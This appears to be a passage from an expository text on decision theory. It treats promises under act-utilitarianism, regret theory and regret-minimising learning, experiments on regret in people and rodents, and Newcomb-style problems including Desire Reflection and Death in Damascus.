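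D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that promises would be useless in a society of act-utilitarians, who judge each act by its own results, if they were all rational and all knew this about one another. Suppose Ann promises to meet Ben at the library. She will go only if going does the most good, which it does only if Ben will be there, and Ben will go only if he expects Ann. Her promise gives her a reason to go only if it has already given Ben a reason to expect her, which it can do only if it has already given her a reason to go. Hodgson concluded that such people would lose the benefits of being able to rely on each other.

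David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972) that nothing in Hodgson's assumptions stops these people from expecting one another to be truthful. The same holds for keeping one's word. Suppose Ann has told Ben she will meet him at the library. A meeting is worth 10, whether at the library or at the station, and a missed meeting is worth 0. If Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann will do as she said, going to the library is worth 6 to him and going to the station is worth 4, so he goes to the library. Ann can work this out, so she goes as well, and each is right to have trusted the other. A little initial trust is therefore enough to sustain the circle of expectations that Hodgson thought vicious. That trust can come from experience of people who keep their word, though rationality and goodwill don't supply it.

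Ann and Ben both want to meet, so neither gives up anything by keeping the promise. For a costly promise like the traveller's, a utilitarian has to justify keeping it by its effect on future trust. Suppose the hospital would do 100 units more good with the money than the driver would. If cheating the driver creates more than a one in 10,000 chance that she abandons the next person she finds in the desert, the traveller should pay her. Few broken promises have such serious consequences, but the calculation shows how a small effect on trust can outweigh a definite gain.

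These reasons concern the future effects of breaking the promise. The driver may be relying on the money, other people may hear that the traveller cheated her, and he may find it easier to cheat the next person. Even a purely selfish agent has some of these reasons, because people who look untrustworthy get left out of useful agreements. But Parfit points out that such an agent only needs to look trustworthy. If it can hide its character, it does better by breaking promises whenever nobody will know. If you promise a dying friend that you will look after his garden, and nobody else hears, most of these reasons for keeping the promise no longer apply once he dies.

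The remaining reasons to pay are about the past. You gave him your word, and perhaps he had once done a great deal for you. The classic utilitarians gave such facts no weight of their own, and the updateless agent doesn't appeal to them either. It pays because agents with that policy do better, not because paying will bring a future benefit, and it would have the same reason to pay if it had promised nothing and owed nobody any thanks.

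A consequentialist can still give the past some weight. Parfit allows for versions of consequentialism on which betrayal is bad in itself, so that the aim is for history as a whole to go as well as possible. Breaking your word to the dead friend would make history worse even if the only other harm is to the garden. But everyone would then share the aim of reducing betrayal, whoever commits it. On this view, you should break your own promise if that would stop two other people from breaking equally serious ones. Most of us think a promise binds the person who made it more strongly than that.

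An outcome-maximising agent could come closer to the ordinary view of promises by counting only its own broken promises as bad. It would then keep its word even when breaking it would stop two other people from breaking theirs. But it would still break one promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow.

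## Regret as a quantity, a motive and a learning signal

When an agent dislikes breaking promises, the promises it has made affect its choices. Regret brings in another part of its past, the options it passed up. Whether those options change what a maximiser does depends on how we measure regret and on what the agent finds out.

### Why minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility

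Write u(a,s) for the utility of act a in state s, where a state settles everything the agent is unsure about. The shortfall regret of a in that state is

r(a,s) = [max over b of u(b,s)] − u(a,s)

where b ranges over all the available acts. It is zero if a was the best act for that state, and otherwise positive.

Suppose each state has a probability p(s) that does not depend on what the agent does. The expected regret of a is then

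Σ p(s) r(a,s) = Σ p(s) [max over b of u(b,s)] − Σ p(s) u(a,s) = M − EU(a)

EU(a) is the expected utility of act a, and M is the expected utility the agent could get if it always learned the state before choosing. M is the same for every act, so it cancels when acts are compared, just as the 60 already spent on the boat does. The act with the lowest expected regret is therefore the one with the highest expected utility.

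For example, take three acts and two equally likely states:

| Act | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Expected utility | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Expected utility and expected regret add up to 9 in every row, which is the average of the best results, 8 and 10. A maximiser picks c and therefore keeps its expected regret as low as possible, but half the time it still ends up with a regret of 8.

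If only a and b were available, the agent would pick a, with an expected utility of 4 and an expected regret of 2. Adding c raises its expected utility to 5 but doubles its expected regret to 4. The forum post *Choice begets regret* gives an example of this pattern. John takes over the family farm, worth 100 to him, when his best option was worth 110. Liam becomes a software developer, worth 300, when he could in principle have run a spaceship company, worth 1,000. Liam is much better off than John, but his regret is 700 and John's is 10. The post, which is explicitly speculative, suggests that people who feel bad in proportion to their regret will feel worse as they gain options, and may also become less effective. The algebra doesn't rule out either effect, because it covers only which option an agent picks.

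The equivalence can fail if the agent's choice affects the probabilities. Suppose a householder can get a guard dog at a cost of 1. If no burglar tries to break in, he ends up with 9 with the dog and 10 without it. If one does try, he ends up with 8 with the dog and 0 without it. The chance of an attempt is 12% without a dog and zero with one. Getting the dog has an expected utility of 9, compared with 8.8 for going without, so a maximiser gets it. But getting the dog has an expected regret of 1, and going without has an expected regret of only 0.12 × 8 = 0.96. Someone minimising regret this way would go without the dog, because he would compare each quiet night with the dog to an equally quiet night without it, ignoring that the dog may have deterred a burglar.

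He can avoid the mistake by using states whose probabilities don't depend on his choice. Either a burglar would come if there were no dog (12%), or no burglar would come in any case (88%). The expected regret is now 0.88 with the dog and 1.08 without it, and expected utility and expected regret add up to 9.88 for each option.

### Savage's minimax rule

In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed a rule for choosing by regret without using probabilities. The agent finds the largest regret each act could lead to, then picks the act for which this regret is smallest.

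If only a and b are available, the best results are 8 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The largest regret is 4 for a and 6 for b, so the rule picks a. If c is also available, the best result in state 2 rises to 10. The largest regrets are then 10 for a, 6 for b and 8 for c, so the rule picks b. Adding c reverses the choice between a and b, even though the agent doesn't choose c. No fixed ranking of the three acts could produce both choices. A defender of the rule could reply that c shows how much there was to gain in state 2, and so how badly a could turn out by comparison.

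The answer changes again if the agent can randomise and judges a random choice by its average regret in each state. Choosing a with probability 4/9 and c with probability 5/9 gives an average regret of about 4.4 in both states. This is lower than 6, so the agent has no reason to choose b.

Savage's minimax regret rule suits someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, but it ignores them even when they are known. Consider a choice between a certain 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or nothing. The largest possible regret is 1 either way, so the rule ranks the options equally, even if the gamble has a 99% chance of paying 2. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) use a similar choice in *Regret in Games* to contrast the rule with their own theory. They regard minimax regret as a practical guide to decisions, not as an account of how people experience regret.

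### Regret as something to avoid

Some theories treat regret as something people will make sacrifices to avoid. In *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982), David Bell suggested that expected utility theory may seem to describe people poorly because their outcomes include more than money. People may feel a loss when they learn that another choice would have done better, and may accept less money to avoid that feeling.

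Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In a choice between a and b, they give the result of a in state s a value of

V(a,s) + R(V(a,s) − V(b,s))

V(a,s) is what the result of choosing a in state s would be worth if the agent had received it without choosing. R is negative when b would have done better (regret) and positive when b would have done worse (rejoicing). The agent prefers a to b if the average of Q(V(a,s) − V(b,s)) over the states is positive, where Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x).

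If R is linear, so that R(x) = kx for some positive k, then Q(x) = (1 + 2k)x. This multiplies every difference by the same positive number, so the agent makes the same choices as someone who maximises the expected value of V.

If Q is convex for positive differences, one large difference counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Preferences can then run in a circle. Suppose someone will draw a red, blue or green ball, with equal chances, and can hold one of these bets:

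| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Q squares each difference and keeps its sign. B beats A by 1 on red and by 1 on blue, while A beats B by 2 on green. The total for A is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so she prefers A to B. By the same arithmetic, she prefers B to C and C to A. She would pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back.

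Her preferences form a circle only when she sees the bets in pairs. If all three are available and she compares each bet with the best result for each colour, every bet has regrets of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so she is indifferent between them. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derives a form of the theory from axioms close to those Savage used for expected utility. He drops transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. He also extends the theory to larger sets of options by letting the preference between two acts depend on which others are available.

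As with the mother's coin toss, someone with these preferences can still be an outcome-maximising agent if her outcomes include more than the final result. Winning 2 when the other bet would have paid 0 is then a different outcome from winning 2 when that bet would have paid 1.

There may also be a moral reason to care about how the alternatives would have turned out. In the talk abstract *Regret Aversion*, Wilkinson (2024) suggests that regret aversion can reflect a partial concern for doing what is objectively best. A doctor might care about having given the drug that actually works better for this patient, as well as about each drug's odds of working. Wilkinson adds that accommodating this concern has drawbacks, and that any plausible way of giving partial weight to what is objectively better has the same drawbacks.

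The evidence for the choice patterns that regret theory predicts is mixed. *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Krähmer and Stone, 2005) reports that early experiments found these patterns, but later ones found that they depend on how researchers present the options. In one study, the patterns largely disappeared once the design controlled for people's tendency to give an event more weight when it appears as several events.

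There is better evidence that people avoid learning what they missed. Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, describes experiments in which he and his colleagues offered people a choice between two about equally attractive gambles, one safer and one riskier. Everyone would see the result of the gamble they chose. Some would also see the result of the safer gamble whatever they chose, and others the result of the riskier one. People tended to choose the gamble whose result they would see anyway, which kept them from finding out how the other had done. Regret aversion can therefore make people take more risks as well as fewer.

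Krähmer and Stone report a similar pattern among Dutch lottery players. The Postcode Lottery draws winning postcodes, so people who don't play can learn from their neighbours that they would have won. Anticipated regret predicted who played this lottery but not who played the State Lottery, where non-players don't find out whether they would have won.

### Regret in games

Battigalli and colleagues define regret as the gap between what a player gets and what the player *believes* another choice would have brought. This differs from shortfall regret whenever the player never learns the facts. (They also let regret grow faster or slower than this gap, but most of their results assume that it is linear.)

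Suppose the gamble between 2 and nothing now pays off 60% of the time, and the alternative is still a certain 1.

| Choice | Average payoff | Average regret if everyone sees the gamble's result | Average regret if only gamblers see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gamble | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A player chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and a gamble that has a 60% chance of paying 2 and otherwise pays nothing. He values each option at its average payoff minus θ times its expected regret, where θ is the weight he puts on avoiding regret. If he sees the gamble's result whichever option he takes, the certain payoff comes with a 60% chance of learning that he could have had 1 more, so its expected regret is 0.6. Gambling has a 40% chance of leaving him with 1 less than the certain payoff, so its expected regret is 0.4. Gambling is therefore worth 1.2 − 0.4θ and the certain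 payoff is worth 1 − 0.6θ, so he gambles however large θ is. If he sees the result only when he gambles, he compares the certain payoff of 1 with the gamble's average of 1.2 and has a regret of 0.2. The certain payoff is then worth 1 − 0.2θ, and he takes it if θ is greater than 1. The gamble would still have paid him 1 more 60% of the time, but he never finds out when.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that linear regret leaves a player's best choices unchanged if what he learns about the other players' strategies and the outcomes of chance doesn't depend on his own strategy. His expected utility is then (1 + θ) times his expected payoff, minus a term that is the same for every strategy, which is essentially the same algebra as for M.

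To apply the theory, we have to decide how chance events would have turned out if the player had chosen differently. Someone who decides against buying a stock may later see that its price rose, and it would presumably have risen even if he had bought it. But someone who leaves a casino without betting and tosses a coin at home learns nothing about how the bet would have turned out. Standard theories can treat the two cases alike, but they differ when regret matters, because only the person who passed up the stock can know what he missed.

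One player's regret can also change what other players do. In the paper's opening example, an agency offers Bob a job that he must accept soon, and he asks for more time. If the agency refuses, he must decide without knowing whether he could get a better job. Suppose a friend at another firm would later tell him what he had missed, and he cares enough about avoiding regret. He would turn the job down without more time, so the agency agrees to wait. If nobody would tell him, he would take the job, so the agency refuses. Standard game theory predicts the same behaviour in both situations, because the information arrives only after everyone has chosen.

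The theory also predicts that bidders compete harder in auctions that hide the losing bids, because winners don't find out how much less they could have paid. And it explains why a football captain might let an equally good teammate take a penalty. If the captain shoots and misses, he sees that the other side of the goal was open and has a regret of 1. If his teammate misses, the captain's regret is only ½, because taking the kick himself would have given a 50% chance of scoring.

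Battigalli and colleagues argue that regret can make someone refuse free and useful information, but their example seems to conflict with their definition of regret. A player can win or lose 1 on a bet. A free signal would reveal whether his chance of winning is 60% or 30%, which are equally likely. They count refusing both the signal and the bet as worth 0. But their definition compares the result with every strategy the player could have followed, including taking the signal and betting only if it is good, which earns 0.1 on average. If θ is the weight on regret, refusing is therefore worth −0.1θ and taking the signal is worth 0.1 − 0.2θ. He should take it for the values of θ they consider, between 0.5 and 1. Their more general result, which doesn't depend on this example, implies that under linear regret, a strategy that reveals more is never better than one that reveals less and earns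 at least as much.

### Regret over a series of choices

When one choice leads to another, an agent can't tell how much to regret the first until it knows how the later ones turn out. Krähmer and Stone call such regret not yet "sunk". Suppose someone puts money into a risky project instead of a safe one and then gets bad news. If she abandons the project, she will certainly regret not having chosen the safe one, whereas if she continues, the project may still succeed and make her original choice look right. Her wish to avoid regret therefore gives her a reason to consider her earlier choice when she decides whether to continue.

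Regret also makes an agent care about what she would have done on the path she didn't take. In one of Krähmer and Stone's examples, a man has become a lawyer instead of a consultant and is deciding how hard to work. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 10 to him, failure is worth 4, and working hard costs 2 but raises his chance of success from 50% to 80%. Taking it easy is worth 7 on average and working hard is worth 6.8, so without regret he would take it easy.

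Suppose he also loses one unit of utility for every unit by which he falls short of the life he believes he would have had as a consultant. If he believes he would have worked hard and succeeded, he compares himself with a life worth 10 − 2 = 8. Taking it easy leaves him 4 short half the time, so it is worth 7 − 2 = 5. Working hard leaves him 6 short a fifth of the time, so it is worth 6.8 − 1.2 = 5.6, and he works hard. If he believes he would have been lazy and unsuccessful, he compares himself with a life worth 4. Taking it easy is then still worth 7 and working hard is worth 6.4, so he takes it easy.

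Krähmer and Stone assume that a lawyer who could have become a consultant understands how the consultant would have reasoned, including the consultant's own thoughts about the lawyer he might have been. This limits the alternative lives he can imagine. They look for a pair of choices in which each possible self is right about the other, and call this a regret equilibrium.

Their model also predicts two opposing tendencies when someone faces a similar choice twice. People may stick with their original choice, even when the evidence favours switching, because switching would show them what they had been missing. But they may also switch to make up for a missed opportunity. The first tendency dominates when the later choice matters little, and switching becomes more likely as that choice matters more.

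An agent like this violates separability, because its best choice depends on a branch of the decision tree that it can no longer reach. But like the opera buyer, it can still choose its highest-ranked outcome at every step.

### Learning from regret

Zeelenberg judges the rationality of what people do with their regret, not of the feeling itself. He thinks that letting experienced regret influence a decision isn't rational, because decisions should depend on future outcomes, but that it can be useful because it helps people learn from their mistakes. This is his reply to the worry that regret is as pointless as honouring sunk costs, since the lost opportunity is gone either way.

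Zeelenberg and Jane Beattie ran an experiment in which people offered another player a share of some money and learned that the player had accepted. Some were then told that they could have offered 2 guilders less, and others that they could have offered 10 less. Those who had overpaid by 10 felt more regret and offered less to a different player in the next round. Zeelenberg attributes the difference to regret on the basis of statistical tests, but the people who overpaid by 10 had also received stronger evidence that others would accept low offers. A maximiser without feelings might have reduced its offer for that reason alone.

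People can also learn the wrong lesson from regret. In a card game described in *Once bitten, twice shy*, the best strategy was to stop after turning over five cards, and most people stopped after about six. People who had just felt regret in a different task turned over more, and 56% of them lost by turning over the eighth card.

Game theorists have built learning rules that treat regret as a number rather than a feeling. One of the simplest is regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After each round, the player works out how much more or less each action would have earned than the one it played, given the opponent's move, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero.

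Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. It plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, for a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 2. The agent chooses its next move in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it then plays scissors and loses to rock, it adds 1 to the total regret for rock and 2 to the total for paper. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

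Whatever the opponent does, the player's average regret for not having played some single action throughout shrinks towards zero. In rock-paper-scissors, its expected value is at most about 0.035 per round after 10,000 rounds. Game theorists call any method with this kind of guarantee "no-regret learning", which overstates the guarantee. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed cycle, a player who spots the pattern can win every round, but playing any single action throughout would only break even. A player that breaks even would therefore satisfy the guarantee and still have a shortfall regret averaging 1 per round.

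The guarantee also treats the opponent's moves as fixed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The opponent starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move. A player that always cooperates earns 3 a round but has a regret of 2 each time, because defecting against that same move would have earned 5. To bring its average regret to zero, the player has to defect in almost every round. The opponent copies it, so the player earns only about 1 a round.

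Regret matching works much better in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players use a no-regret method, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time.

Poker has far too many possible situations for a player to treat each complete strategy as a single action. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps separate regret totals for each situation the player can distinguish. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's play would lead to that situation if the player always acted to reach it. For example, if calling a bet would have earned 3 more than the player's current strategy, and this weight is one tenth, the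 method adds 0.3 to the total for calling. Keeping these regrets low in every situation keeps the regret for the whole strategy low. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster version to compute a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em.

A player using regret matching isn't strictly an outcome-maximising agent, because it chooses actions at random in proportion to their regret totals, not by expected utility. It doesn't honour sunk costs either, since a new player given the same totals would choose with the same probabilities, even if it had never lost a round.

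### Brain damage, rats and the feeling of regret

The learning rule does some of what people do when they regret something, so evidence that a creature compares what happened with what might have been doesn't show that it feels anything. People, however, can report their feelings. In 2004 Nathalie Camille and colleagues studied patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. In a gambling task, healthy people's feelings about their result depended on what the other gamble would have paid. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review, reports that these alternative results didn't influence the patients, who didn't report regret when another choice would have been better. Krähmer and Stone note that the patients could still be disappointed, though less than usual. *Counterfactual thinking in psychiatric and neurological diseases*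 (2021) reports that they also didn't adjust their gambles to avoid future regret.

This suggests that a person can know that a gamble has gone badly without feeling regret about it. But the patients lacked both the feeling and the usual change in behaviour, so the study doesn't show that the missing feeling caused the missing change. The patients may also have failed to think about the alternative. Another review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, reports that patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the larger region that includes the orbitofrontal cortex, think less often about what might have been, but do as well as healthy people when specific questions guide them. If Camille's patients were similar, such questions could have helped them work out what they had missed.

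Researchers have also tried to change regret directly. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* (2021), people played a gambling game while receiving a weak electric current through the scalp. In the fifth trial, people who received one pattern of stimulation rated their regret 2.03 on average, compared with 4.06 for those who received a sham treatment. Reversing the current also lowered the ratings in that trial, but not significantly. In the sixth trial, the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

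The best-known animal evidence comes from Adam Steiner and David Redish, who in 2014 tested rats in Restaurant Row, the maze with four food counters. They looked at cases where a rat turned down a short wait and then met a long one at the next counter. According to the summary in *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, these rats were likely to look back towards the food they had skipped. They were also more likely to accept the long wait than rats in comparable situations without a missed opportunity, and they spent less time eating the food when it came.

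Brain recordings suggest that rats can represent an option they didn't choose. In *The Road Not Taken* (2012), when a rat made a mistake and found no food, activity in its orbitofrontal cortex briefly represented the place where it could have found some. Disappointment alone would more likely weaken the signal for the place where the rat was. The paper calls this the experience of regret, but the recordings show only that the rat's brain represented the alternative.

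The behaviour is also hard to interpret because people don't show the same pattern. In a similar task in a virtual maze, people who had just passed up a good offer were less likely to accept a poor one, whereas rats were more likely to. Someone who feels regret might take a bad offer to make up for the loss or refuse it to avoid making things worse, so neither response is a reliable sign of regret.

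Research on mice suggests that regret and sunk costs may be connected. *Mice learn to avoid regret* (2018) distinguishes the immediate effects of a mistake from learning to avoid such mistakes in future. A 2025 study, *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, examines the immediate effects of accepting a long wait that the mouse would have done better to skip. A mouse that then gives up waiting is more likely to accept a poor offer at the next counter. In female mice, a treatment that altered one molecule in the prefrontal cortex strengthened both this tendency and the sunk-cost effect seen in the Restaurant Row task. The researchers propose that waiting makes the food seem more valuable, and that a mouse that leaves without eating carries this extra value over to its next choice.

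## Whether a maximiser can foresee that it will regret its choice

When the opera buyer pays for her ticket, she knows there is a 40% chance that she will later wish she had kept the money. No agent that takes good gambles can avoid regrets of this kind. But if she were certain before paying that she would later wish she hadn't, that would seem to be a good reason not to pay. Several theorists have tried to base a test of rational choice on this idea.

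### Regret that reveals a mistake

Hammond's 2022 paper sets aside bad luck and surprises that the agent couldn't have predicted because its model of the situation was too simple. That leaves mistakes like the one Savage's car buyer makes about the radio. Savage told that story to explain why he changed his mind about the Allais paradox. He had reported the popular preferences, then realised that they violated independence and concluded that he had made a similar error.

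Hammond imagines a rule that labels some of the consequences in any finite set as regrettable. The rule can't label all of them, because the agent has to end up with something. If only two consequences are available and the rule labels one regrettable, the agent counts as preferring the other. Hammond calls a family of preferences "prerational" if some way of behaving leads, from every point in every finite decision tree, to exactly those available consequences that aren't regrettable.

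Circular preferences fail this test. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When all three are available, at least one must not be regrettable. Say it is A. Now suppose the agent must first either take B or move on to a choice between A and C. If it moves on, it takes C, because A is regrettable when C is the only alternative. It therefore never ends up with A, even though A was supposed to be acceptable when all three are available. A similar sequence of choices creates the same problem if we assume instead that B or C is not regrettable.

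Hammond proves that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, when two gambles differ only in their outcomes if a certain event happens, the agent must rank the gambles as it would rank those outcomes if it knew that the event had happened.

Many people violate the sure-thing principle in a well-known case from Daniel Ellsberg. One ball is drawn from a bag that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. They would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. Someone who learned that it wasn't yellow would face a choice between red and black both times, so she should prefer the same colour both times.

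As in 1988, Hammond must also assume continuity to conclude that the agent maximises expected utility. He needs further assumptions to show that the agent's preferences reveal probabilities for uncertain events. Even then, the agent can't give any possible event a probability of zero.

The theorem is less about regret than its wording suggests, because the regrettable consequences are just the ones the agent doesn't choose. "Avoiding regret" and "choosing by one's preferences" therefore describe the same behaviour. Like Hammond's 1988 theorem, the theorem also treats each later choice as a fresh problem. Frieda, who wants to carry out the plan she preferred at the start, could say that she won't necessarily regret an option she would reject if she were starting afresh.

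Itzhak Gilboa, whom Hammond quotes, proposes a more personal test. Behaviour is irrational for someone if, after seeing an analysis of her choices, she would like to change them or to choose differently in similar situations. By this test, Savage's original answers to the Allais paradox were irrational for him, because the analysis made him want to change them. But someone else could study the same analysis, stand by the same answers and be rational. Gilboa thinks people may differ in how much they value transitivity, just as they differ in how much they value wealth. His test therefore can't show that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and its result may depend on how persuasively someone presents the analysis.

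### Newcomb's problem

So far, the agent's choice has given it no evidence about facts that the choice can't affect. In Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969, the choice does give such evidence. A transparent box, A, contains $1,000. A closed box, B, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only B, or you can take both. Someone who predicts such choices with 99% accuracy has already put the million in B if she predicted that you would take only B, and has left B empty otherwise.

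| Choice | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Maximising expected utility doesn't settle what to do, because there are two ways to choose the probabilities. Evidential decision theory weights each result of an option by how likely it would be if you learned that you had chosen that option. Taking only B is good evidence that B is full, so its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000, so an evidential agent takes only B.

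Causal decision theory counts only what a choice can cause. Your choice cannot change what is in B, so the probability p that B is full is the same for both options. Taking only B is worth p × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. A causal agent therefore takes both, whatever p is.

An agent that takes only B can be certain of a shortfall regret of 1,000, because both boxes together always hold 1,000 more than B alone. An agent that takes both has no shortfall. But the agent that takes only B usually leaves with a million, while the agent that takes both usually leaves with a thousand.

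### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret a decision. He turns this into a principle called Desire Reflection, under which how desirable she now finds an option should equal her present expectation of how desirable she will find it later.

The principle allows tastes to change. According to *No Regrets*, you can prefer the taste of bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But you can't rationally want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

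Arntzenius's argument against evidential decision theory concerns Mary, who faces Newcomb's problem. (He uses smaller sums, but the reasoning is the same.) Before choosing, she prefers to take only box B. Later, when she has forgotten her choice, someone shows her what was in the boxes. Whether B held 1,000,000 or nothing, she hopes she took both boxes, because that would have given her 1,000 more. She knew beforehand that she would see the contents, so she chose to take only B while certain that she would later hope she had taken both.

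If Mary is sure that she will take only B, she thinks there is a 99% chance that she will find it full. She therefore expects taking both boxes to have a desirability of 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000 once she has seen inside, but its desirability for her now is only 11,000. A causal agent avoids this reversal because it prefers taking both boxes before and after seeing inside.

Mary's forgetfulness isn't essential. *No Regrets* also describes a version in which she shares a bank account with Rosie and doesn't know what Rosie will choose. Mary at first hopes that Rosie will take only B, but after seeing what is in the boxes, she hopes that Rosie will take both.

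The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies in a blog post, *Desire Reflection*, that sensible choices can violate the principle too. Suppose Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without one, an administrative error still gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning it. Buying is worth $499 on average and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she buys. Later she forgets whether she bought a ticket, and then learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she now hopes she didn't buy a ticket, because then she would have saved the dollar.

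Mary was right to buy the ticket, and a causal agent would do the same, because buying raises her chance of winning. Yet she could be certain beforehand that she would later hope she hadn't bought it. Schwarz concludes that we should reject Arntzenius's principle. He keeps a weaker one, which requires only that Mary agree now with the value she would later give an option in each particular case. She does, because she will value not having bought a ticket at $1,000 only if she has won, and winning without a ticket is already worth $1,000 to her.

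In the lottery, Mary makes the same mistake as the householder who compared a quiet night with a guard dog to an equally quiet night without one. She compares winning with a ticket to winning without one, and ignores that the ticket probably made her win. One could repair Desire Reflection by applying it only when the agent learns something that its choice couldn't have affected. The lottery would no longer be a counterexample, and the evidential agent would still violate the principle in Newcomb's problem. But a defender of evidential theory needn't accept the repair, because it already assumes that causal influence is what matters.

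### Wishing to have been another kind of agent

Agents that take both boxes face the opposite complaint, known as "why ain'cha rich?". They average 11,000, whereas agents that take only B average 990,000. A common answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. A prize for always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet wouldn't make that way of choosing wise. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the comparison is unfair because Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they decide, and anyone can take one box.

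Arntzenius dismisses the complaint, and a causal agent can answer it. After taking both boxes and finding B empty, the agent has no reason to wish it had left the $1,000 behind, because then it would have nothing. It may wish that, when the predictor studied it, it had been the kind of agent that takes only B.

Before the prediction, a causal agent would bind itself to taking only B, just as it would bind itself to pay the driver in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A causal agent smokes, and it would refuse an offer to bind itself not to, because binding itself couldn't reduce its risk of cancer.

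A causal agent can therefore foresee that it will wish it had been a different kind of agent in Newcomb's problem, though not in the smoking lesion problem. In Newcomb's problem, an updateless agent acts on that wish by taking only box B. It usually ends up rich, but it can foresee getting 1,000 less than the two boxes contain.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent prefers the same option whatever it expects to choose. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) adapts an old story to show that this isn't always so. In *Death in Damascus*, a man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says that he will come for him tomorrow. Death is surprised because he knows that their appointment is in Aleppo. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day.

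Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks ahead from very reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. Suppose survival is worth 100, death is worth 0, and the book is right 99% of the time. The value a causal agent assigns to going to each city then depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to go there.

| Chance he gives to going to Aleppo | Expected utility of Aleppo | Expected utility of Damascus |
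|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 100% | 1 | 99 |

Whether the man decides on Aleppo or Damascus, he then concludes that Death is probably waiting there and that he should have chosen the other city. This happens without any bad luck or oversight on his part. Hammond's theorem doesn't apply to his case because its decision trees have probabilities that stay fixed while the agent decides.

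An evidential agent values either city at 1, so it is indifferent. It also has nothing to regret after deciding, provided it learns only which city it will go to. *No Regrets* points out that the agent can still regret its decision if deliberating also changes how likely it thinks each result is, given a particular choice.

### Egan, Joyce and Arntzenius

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that such cases refute causal decision theory. In his best-known example, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he believes that almost nobody except a psychopath would press the button.

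Suppose pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. At first he thinks there is only a 5% chance he is a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so causal theory seems to recommend pressing. But suppose 90% of people who would press are psychopaths. Once he has decided to press, he should value pressing at 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to press, and that a theory that recommends pressing must be wrong.

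In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) replies that Egan makes the man commit before he has considered all the evidence about what pressing would cause. His own inclination to press is part of that evidence. As he leans towards pressing, he should become more worried that he is a psychopath, and this makes him lean back. If only 1% of people who wouldn't press are psychopaths, his opinions balance when he thinks there is a one in eleven chance that he will press. The chance that he is a psychopath is then also one in eleven, and both options are worth 0.

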